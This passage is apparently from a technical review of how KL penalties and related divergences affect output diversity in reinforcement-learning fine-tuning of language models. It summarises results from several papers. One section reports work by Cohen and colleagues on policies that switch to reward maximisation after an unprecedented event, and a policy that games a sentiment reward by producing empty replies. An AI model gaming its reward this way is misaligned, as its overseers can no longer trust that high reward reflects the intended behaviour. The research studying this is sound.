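Here $R$ is the score on held-out problems, $H$ is the policy's entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $H$ is an average per token, $e^H$ is the branching factor. The score rises linearly as $e^H$ falls, reaching a maximum of $b - a$ at zero entropy. If the same formula held for penalised runs, any penalty that kept entropy high would also keep the score low.

Cui and colleagues tested a penalty on the KL from the reference and, separately, an entropy bonus, and found both ineffective at controlling entropy collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits the KL penalty from its training because recent work found that its effect on reasoning tasks was often negligible or counterproductive.

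### A planning task with a provable loss of variety

Lost variety is easier to measure on a task where researchers can check every possible answer. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* uses a network of 100 nodes joined by one-way links. A one-layer transformer receives a start node and a target node and must write a valid path between them. The paper measures diversity as the average number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples for the same pair.

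Without a penalty, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training pairs, but its diversity kept falling until it produced only one path per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs then began to fall too. With a penalty, it continued to produce many paths per pair, but its training accuracy levelled off below 100 per cent. A larger coefficient gave more diversity and lower training accuracy. Like the other sweeps, this one compares coefficients rather than measured divergences.

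The same paper proves that, without a penalty, diversity tends to fall even when every path the model writes is correct and earns the same reward. Suppose that $m$ next nodes are valid, and that the model converts scores $f_k$ into probabilities. Each update raises the score of the sampled node and lowers every score in proportion to its probability. Averaged over which node the model samples, these changes cancel exactly. The KL from an even spread $U$ over the valid nodes to the policy $q$ is

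$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,q) = \log\sum_k e^{f_k} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_k f_k - \log m$$

This is a convex function of the scores, so random changes that average to zero can only raise it on average. The policy therefore tends to drift away from an even spread by chance, even though all paths have the same reward.

A similar drift might explain why some runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 settled on 2, which the base model gave less often. However, the proof assumes that the model learns from every correct answer, whereas GRPO makes no reward-driven update when every response in a group is correct.

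The penalty counteracts the drift by favouring the base model's proportions. At a stable point, any next node that the policy still uses has a probability proportional to

$$q_{\text{base}}(k)\,e^{p(k)/\lambda}$$

where $p(k)$ is the chance that a path through node $k$ turns out to be valid and $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient. If a valid node has a low probability under the base model, the penalty helps to stop it from disappearing but also keeps it rare. This is why the benefit depends on how good the base model is.

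### An early sweep with the opposite result

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and compared their word sequences and meanings. At $\beta = 0.05$, summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

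They then repeated the training with KL coefficients $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Larger coefficients made the summaries less varied and generally worse. They reported $\beta$ but not the KL reached.

This is hard to explain as a property of the optimal policy. As $\beta$ increases, the optimum approaches the reference, which here was the fine-tuned model with more varied outputs, so a strong enough penalty should restore variety. Training more likely missed the optimum at large $\beta$, but Kirk and colleagues leave the cause open.

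### What a coefficient implies about the KL

A fixed coefficient does limit the KL, though often very loosely. If the trained policy scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the gain in reward is at most 1. A KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.3 therefore limits the KL to 3.3 nats, and 0.001 limits it to 1,000 nats. Even with a KL of 3.3 nats, a policy could drop outputs that make up 96 per cent of what the reference produces. These limits assume that $\beta$ multiplies the KL of whole responses and that training does not rescale the rewards, but GRPO does rescale them.

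Each increase in the KL penalty during a sweep can preserve more variety, even if a small KL is enough for complete collapse. Suppose the common answer in the example with $10^{12}$ rare answers earns a reward of 1 and each rare answer earns 0.9. The table shows the optimal policy at four penalty coefficients, with entropy and KL in nats.

| $\beta$ | Share of the common answer | Entropy | Reverse KL |
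|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58.3% | 12.2 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 8.0 | 0.111 |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 1.1 | 0.543 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.002 | 0.693 |

A plot of entropy against $\beta$ would correctly show that stronger penalties preserve variety. But all four policies, including the one with almost no entropy, would fit within a KL budget of 1 nat. The trend in the ModeBench and planning experiments is therefore compatible with the weak guarantees of a KL budget.

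### Entropy and KL from the same run

Measuring how much entropy real training loses per nat of KL requires both quantities at the same checkpoints. *ReCo* (2026) gives them for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, comparing GRPO with a reweighted version of it. At the final step, the KL values were on a similar scale, but entropy was about four times as high under the reweighted version (0.164) as under GRPO (0.041).

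Reverse KL is cross-entropy minus entropy. Suppose both figures are averages per token, and that the two divergences from the original model are equal. GRPO's cross-entropy must then be lower than the reweighted version's by the same amount as its entropy, 0.123 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token response, the average surprisal of GRPO's outputs under the original model would be 123 nats lower. GRPO would then have lost more entropy at the same KL by concentrating on text that was already likely under the original model.

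The minimum KL needed for such a loss of entropy depends on the reference model. Reeb and Wolf's bound holds for every reference model, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it guarantees only that losing 123 nats of entropy over 1,000 tokens requires at least 0.0002 nats of KL. If the surprisal of whole responses followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 nats, the minimum would be about 15 nats. A developer could narrow this range by sampling responses from the reference model and measuring how much their surprisal varies.

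### Training with a fixed KL budget

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL budget may not keep a policy close to human behaviour. A model trained to imitate people cannot predict with certainty what they would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to give some probability to things they would never do. Reinforcement learning can amplify that probability.

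They prove this for an idealised imitator that combines the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Any of these programs can be modified by adding an instruction to start maximising reward once some event happens. If the addition takes $\Delta$ bits, the new program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Both programs make the same predictions until the event first happens, so no amount of training data from before then can change that ratio.

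When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times its probability under the reward-maximising policy. Switching to that policy has a reverse KL of at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats, which is the $\log(1/p)$ formula with $p = 2^{-\Delta}$. A limit of 20 nats would allow any switch that takes up to 28 bits to describe. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

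No one can run this imitator, so the experiments tested the idea on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. In each 256-token conversation, the policy wrote a teacher's lines and the base model wrote the student's. A classifier rewarded the policy for positive sentiment in the student's replies.

The first experiments used a constant penalty per token, but no suitable coefficient was found. Once the policy discovered a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too weak to matter, and a coefficient large enough to stop this prevented the policy from learning at all. A hard limit on the KL, built into the policy, replaced the penalty. At each token, a small network output changes to the base model's probabilities and set how much of the remaining KL budget to use. A search then adjusted the mix of the changed distribution and the base model's until the KL matched that amount.

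Three runs had a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had gained much less reward than the others.

The policies learned to give empty replies, because a silent teacher tended to produce a silent student, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The 20-nat policies used much of their KL budget on the first few empty lines, after which the base model was likely to continue the silence. They also changed the line spacing to fit more exchanges into the conversation. The 10-nat policies followed the same strategy less reliably, because their budget was too small to force every reply to be empty.

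As in the example of the memorised speech, a few early choices used up most of the KL.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one from the policy with the smaller KL budget. The base model counts as a policy with a budget of zero.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
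| 10-nat policy against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A tighter KL budget kept the conversation more varied, in line with most of the $\beta$ sweeps, but variety still fell markedly at 10 nats. The judge's opinion is only a rough substitute for measured entropy. The reward also favored silence unusually strongly, and training changed only a small network on top of Mixtral. The experiment shows that a policy can become this repetitive within 10 to 20 nats, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

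Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the policy's KL from real conversations exceeds 10 nats, even though its KL from the model trained to imitate them does not. A small KL between the policy and the model, and another between real conversations and the model, do not limit the KL between the policy and real conversations.

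One proposal is to replace the reference with a more cautious imitator. For each action, this imitator assigns at most the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible predictor of human behaviour, and it asks for help when those predictors disagree. No practical version exists yet.

Training also continued with 512-token conversations and the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget, because more of each conversation came after the model switched to empty replies.

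## Training experiments that split or replace the penalty

Changing $\beta$ scales the entropy and cross-entropy parts of the KL penalty together. Other experiments weight the two parts separately or use a different divergence. Several produced more varied outputs at similar quality, but they don't show that reverse KL was the main cause of the lost variety. On formal proofs, a strong reverse KL penalty preserved about as much variety as training with forward KL.

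### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

Slocum and colleagues call their method Soft Preference Learning (SPL). It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy, not the typicality bias that the same letter stood for earlier. When $\alpha = \beta$, this is the ordinary penalised objective. A larger $\alpha$ adds an entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha - \beta$, so the optimum has the form that GX-Chen and colleagues derived for that combination:

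$$\pi_{\alpha,\beta}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Slocum and colleagues motivate the method with raters who disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. Reward models usually assume that these odds equal $e$ raised to the difference in reward, so the reward gap is log 4, or 1.39. If both responses are equally likely under the reference, the optimal policy with an ordinary penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the preferred response $4^{10}$ times as likely as the other. It gives the preferred response 99.9999 per cent of the time, with a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power.

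Raising $\alpha$ above $\beta$ softens this effect. The optimum is also

$$\pi_{\alpha,\beta}(y) \propto \left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \propto \pi_\beta(y)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the tilted distribution. The exponent applies to the probability of a complete response, so $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole sequences. At a ratio of 2, each response's new probability is proportional to the square root of its old one. In the example, that lowers the first response's share only to 99.9 per cent. Matching the raters' 80 per cent takes a ratio of 10.

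Unlike a token temperature, a sequence temperature never changes which of two complete responses is more likely. Slocum and colleagues consider this an important advantage, because the best responses remain the most likely. But a high temperature of either kind can still produce incoherent text, because incoherent strings vastly outnumber coherent ones and can together receive a large share of the probability. If each token's probabilities did not depend on earlier tokens, the two kinds of temperature would give identical results.

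### Chat, repeated sampling and calibration

Slocum and colleagues used a version of DPO with the same optimum and kept $\beta$ at 0.1 in all experiments. For chat, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preference data with $\alpha/\beta$ between 1 and 11, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared SPL with ordinary DPO sampled at higher token temperatures.

The experiments compared whole trade-off curves, rather than diversity at equal quality, for three measures of quality and three of diversity. The diversity measures were the distance between the responses' embeddings and a language model's ratings of how much the responses disagreed and how much their content varied. SPL gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations. When the comparison included sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens, SPL was best in six of the nine.

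One prompt asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model often named the doctor Amelia. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but filled some with non-words. SPL at a ratio of 2 varied the names and kept the text mostly readable. SPL's outputs were never mostly nonsense, even at a ratio of 11. The exact optimum at such a ratio could be mostly nonsense, so SPL's outputs probably stayed coherent partly because training started from a fluent model and stopped after 5,000 steps.

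Losing variety can also hurt problem-solving. Suppose 60 per cent of preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40 per cent use another. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ordinary optimum uses the first technique 98 per cent of the time, which works poorly on problems that only the second can solve. To test this, Slocum and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem from another Mistral-7B model, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems.

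| Training and temperature | GSM8K hard, best of 128 | MATH hard, best of 128 | GSM8K medium, best of 128 | GSM8K easy, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, token temperature 1 | 48.8% | 28.0% | 85.3% | 34.2% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 54.1% | 30.6% | 80.2% | 26.4% |
| SPL, $\alpha/\beta = 1.1$ | 58.3% | 29.2% | 81.1% | 24.3% |
| SPL, $\alpha/\beta = 1.2$ | 43.1% | 31.9% | 74.4% | 21.9% |

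SPL solved the most hard problems, although the best ratio differed between GSM8K and MATH. It did worse than ordinary DPO on medium problems and on single attempts at easy ones, so the extra variety reduced quality. Slocum and colleagues also report that 30 to 40 per cent of the DPO model's samples were duplicates. When they discarded tokens much less likely than the top choice, SPL still did best on hard MATH problems, but DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems.

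The calibration test measured how well the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice answers match how often those answers are right. On two standard benchmarks, DPO made calibration worse than in the fine-tuned starting model, while SPL at higher ratios made it better, with accuracy similar to DPO's. The relevant diversity here was the spread of probability over four letters. The result provides little evidence about sequence temperature in particular, because sequence temperature and token temperature are the same for a one-token answer.

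### Reward gaps, small coefficients and the KL term

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term. The loss could instead come from a small KL coefficient, which magnifies differences in reward. The formula for the optimum shows when each explanation applies. The table gives the first response's share, out of two responses, in two cases. In the first case, the reference model gives both responses equal probability and raters split 80 to 20. In the second, the reference model splits 90 to 10 and raters are evenly divided.

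| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Even reference, raters 80/20 | Reference 90/10, even raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 90% |

When the reference gives the responses equal probability, $\alpha$ is the only coefficient that matters, so removing the cross-entropy term changes nothing. An ordinary KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ then reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. Collapse in this case therefore comes from a reward gap that is large relative to the coefficient. When raters are evenly divided, an ordinary penalty of any strength preserves the reference's imbalance, and only a $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$ makes the responses more equal.

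The experiments with SPL cannot separate these explanations, because only $\alpha$ was raised while $\beta$ was fixed, and variety should increase under either explanation. A better test would compare raising $\alpha$ alone with raising both weights, using the same $\alpha$ in each case. If the two produced the same variety at the same quality, the size of the coefficient would be the likelier cause. If raising $\alpha$ alone produced more variety, the cross-entropy term would be at least partly responsible.

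### Maximising entropy subject to a quality constraint

Some of that second comparison is available from *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. Its method, QEMPO, starts from a different problem: find the policy with the most entropy whose average reward is at least that of the ordinary penalised optimum. The solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

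where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the reward constraint. The reference model has dropped out. A variant, QEMPO-KL, adds a limit on the reverse KL and brings the reference back with an exponent below 1.

Both solutions belong to the same family as SPL's. QEMPO is the case $\alpha = 1/\lambda$ and $\beta = 0$, and collecting terms in QEMPO-KL's training loss gives SPL's loss with $\alpha$ greater than $\beta$. The researchers chose the weights directly instead of solving for the ones that meet the reward constraint, so the method does not guarantee equal quality.

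They tested it on four small open models. For each, they averaged measures of variety in words, meaning and grammar over repeated responses to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and had GPT-4o score their quality. The results for the two larger models were as follows.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B diversity | Qwen2.5-7B quality | Llama-3.1-8B diversity | Llama-3.1-8B quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
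| None | 37.3 | 7.78 | 39.5 | 7.67 |
| Ordinary penalty | 37.0 | 7.90 | 38.0 | 7.80 |
| SPL | 40.8 | 7.82 | 37.2 | 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 38.7 | 7.92 | 39.2 | 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 38.3 | 7.96 | 39.7 | 7.31 |

QEMPO produced more diverse outputs than the ordinary penalty on all four models, at equal or better quality. SPL produced the most varied outputs on Qwen2.5-7B but did badly on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this instability to SPL's separate treatment of entropy and cross-entropy. Since QEMPO-KL's loss has the same form, the choice of weights is a more likely explanation.

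A sweep on Qwen2.5-1.5B gives better evidence about the cause of lost diversity. Converting its settings to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives these results:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 (ordinary penalty) | 40.4 | 6.30 |
| 0.010 | 0.006 | 42.5 | 6.36 |
| 0.010 | 0 | 43.6 | 6.31 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 41.9 | 6.35 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 42.5 | 6.43 |
| 0.016 | 0.010 | 42.9 | 6.34 |
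| 0.001 | 0 | 41.8 | 6.30 |

With the entropy weight $\alpha$ fixed at 0.010, diversity rose as the cross-entropy weight $\beta$ fell, and quality hardly changed. This suggests that the cross-entropy term caused some of the lost diversity. The policy without a cross-entropy term was more varied than the one with the ordinary penalty, even with a tenth of the ordinary entropy weight. A small coefficient alone would not explain this difference. Diversity also rose with $\alpha$ when $\beta$ was fixed, so the entropy weight matters too.

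This sweep covers one small model, trained for a single pass over the data at a low learning rate. Changing the weights also changes the size of each update, so the policies may differ in how far training moved them as well as in what direction. The sweep also doesn't include a run with the ordinary penalty and a larger $\beta$.

When the reference was removed in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, entropy sometimes rose too far and the reward dropped sharply. Encouraging entropy only when the answers were correct fixed this. With this change, QEMPO and QEMPO-KL were about as accurate as the ordinary penalty on a single attempt and solved more problems when given many attempts, especially on harder problem sets.

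### Forward KL as a penalty and as a fit

Training can use forward KL as a penalty or as a loss for fitting the policy. The penalty subtracts a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ from the reward, which discourages the policy from dropping any response that the reference produces. Fitting minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_S$ is the filtered model, the reference conditioned on correctness. If the reference is right a quarter of the time, three-quarters of the responses that the penalty protects are wrong, whereas fitting protects only the correct ones.

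Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, show that the fit amounts to the familiar procedure of sampling from the reference, discarding the wrong answers, and training the policy to imitate the rest.

*The Choice of Divergence* uses a method between the two. Before training, the researchers sampled eight responses to each question and separated the questions the model nearly always got right from the rest. They applied forward KL only to the first set, using correct responses from the reference, and trained on the second set with reward alone. In the comparison runs, they applied the reverse KL penalty to all training questions.

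The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the Bird benchmark, then also tested it on Spider, a second query benchmark, and on mathematics. The single-attempt column gives scores when the model always chooses the most probable token. The mathematics column gives pass@k averaged over six sets, with $k$ between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
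|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL on all questions | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on mastered questions | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the three trained models had nearly equal quality, and the two penalties gave nearly equal pass@16. Forward KL's advantage appeared on tasks outside the training set. The reverse KL runs otherwise used DAPO's settings, so comparing their row with DAPO's shows the effect of adding the penalty. The penalty helped on both query benchmarks and hurt on mathematics. These results fit poorly with the paper's claim that reverse KL actively accelerates the loss of knowledge.

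The forward KL runs also differed in which questions had a penalty and in training on stored correct answers, so the gap may not come from the direction of the divergence. The choice of questions can substantially change the results. In a test with Jensen–Shannon divergence, extending the penalty from mastered questions to all questions raised pass@16 on Bird from 72.4 to 76.6 but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 62.8 to 57.4.

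When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, forward KL gave a higher average pass@k than reverse KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 70.4 with forward KL and 68.0 with reverse KL, but nearly all of the difference came from five questions in two 30-question AIME sets. Llama averaged 54.4 and 49.6, a larger difference that was spread over more benchmarks. Average single-attempt accuracy was also about a point higher with forward KL for both models.

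A smaller experiment directly measured which kinds of solution a model used. The researchers built a model that answered database questions in five styles, then sampled 32 answers per question after training. With reverse KL, most answers used one style, while with forward KL the model kept several. If the styles were equally accurate, the optimum under reverse KL would have kept their original proportions, so the collapse must have come from the training process.

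### Fitting the filtered model to formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues trained policies towards the filtered model with a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. With $s$ for the position in the family, the divergence from a target $p$ is

$$D_s(\pi,p) = \frac{1-\sum_y \pi(y)^s\,p(y)^{1-s}}{s(1-s)}$$

It approaches forward KL as $s$ goes to 0 and reverse KL as $s$ goes to 1. To minimise it, they sampled answers from the policy and gave each a training reward of

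$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-s} - 1$$

capped at 10. A wrong answer has $p(y) = 0$ and always gets −1. A correct answer gets more if the policy has made it rarer than it is under the filtered model. If it has become ten times rarer, the reward is 9 at $s = 0$, 2.2 at $s = 0.5$ and only 0.002 at $s = 0.999$. Near the reverse KL end, then, all correct answers earn almost the same and little encourages the policy to keep the rare ones.

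The divergence also splits into a part for accuracy and a part for variety. If $\rho$ is the policy's accuracy and $\pi^+$ is the policy's distribution over correct answers alone, then

$$D_s(\pi,p) = \frac{1-\rho^s}{s(1-s)} + \rho^s D_s(\pi^+,p)$$

At 70 per cent accuracy, the first term is 0.36 in the forward KL limit, 0.65 at $s = 0.5$ and 300 at $s = 0.999$. At $s = 0.999$, one more percentage point of accuracy can outweigh more than 10 nats of divergence among the correct answers. Dymetman, a co-author of this study, described the same imbalance for small $\beta$.

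The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200. They measured coverage by pass@256, and variety by the entropy of the lemmas the model used across 256 attempts at each problem.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Lemma entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
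| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, reverse KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Forward KL fit, $s = 0$ | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| Fit at $s = 0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| Fit at $s = 0.96$ | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| Fit at $s = 0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

At this strength, a reverse KL penalty to the reference protected variety about as well as a forward KL fit to the filtered model. Their pass@256 scores differ by two problems out of 200, and their lemma entropies are almost the same. Both lost much of the accuracy that GRPO gained without a penalty.

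The best evidence for intermediate divergences is the run at $s = 0.96$, which nearly matched unpenalised GRPO on accuracy and solved ten more problems within 256 attempts. But the run at 0.97 had a pass@256 of only 81.5 per cent, so part of the gain may be noise. ReMax, a reinforcement learning method used here without a KL penalty, also reached a pass@256 of 84.5 per cent at similar accuracy. Lemma entropy includes failed attempts too, so it can fall just because a model makes fewer errors.

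On one problem the researchers examined closely, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. The original model already assigned this proof a high probability, so this is a real example of collapse that adds little to the reverse KL.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that variety is lost because of the divergence used to approximate the filtered model, not the filtered model itself. They leave open whether the divergence changes the best policy the model can represent or only the path that training takes. To test this, they suggest raising $s$ gradually during training. If the final policy kept more variety than one trained at a high $s$ throughout, that would show that the path matters.

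### A contrary result on mathematics

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* is mainly about how the penalty enters training. GRPO usually adds a separate penalty at each token, which ignores how an early token affects the divergence at later ones. The proposed method instead sums the log-ratios from each token to the end of the response and subtracts a multiple of that sum from the token's training signal. The paper also found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL.

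For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, this raised pass@16 on the 2024 AIME to 63.9 per cent, compared with 51.3 for the usual penalty and 53.1 for no penalty, and left the policy with higher entropy. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did better, at 46.5 per cent against 41.1. Two runs with the same divergence can therefore differ considerably because of how the code applies it.

The researchers compared the two directions of KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With the K3 estimator, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8 against 75.6 per cent). Forward KL was ahead on the 2025 AIME (18.9 against 11.8 per cent). Changing the estimator by subtracting an average from the KL term lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score to 68.3 per cent, below forward KL's 75.2, although reverse KL still led on four benchmarks.

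The researchers suggest that forward KL "keeps entropy higher than is useful for math reasoning". If so, forward KL preserved more variety, but some of it was among wrong answers. Pass@16 depends on both accuracy and variety, and the comparison did not hold accuracy equal, so it cannot show which penalty kept more of the correct solutions.

The two groups also implemented forward KL differently. *The Choice of Divergence* used stored samples from the reference, in which the kinds of answer that the policy has lost still appear as often as they did before training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* estimated the divergence from the policy's own samples, which seldom contain kinds of answer that the policy has nearly lost. A forward KL penalty estimated this way can therefore miss the same losses as a reverse KL penalty.
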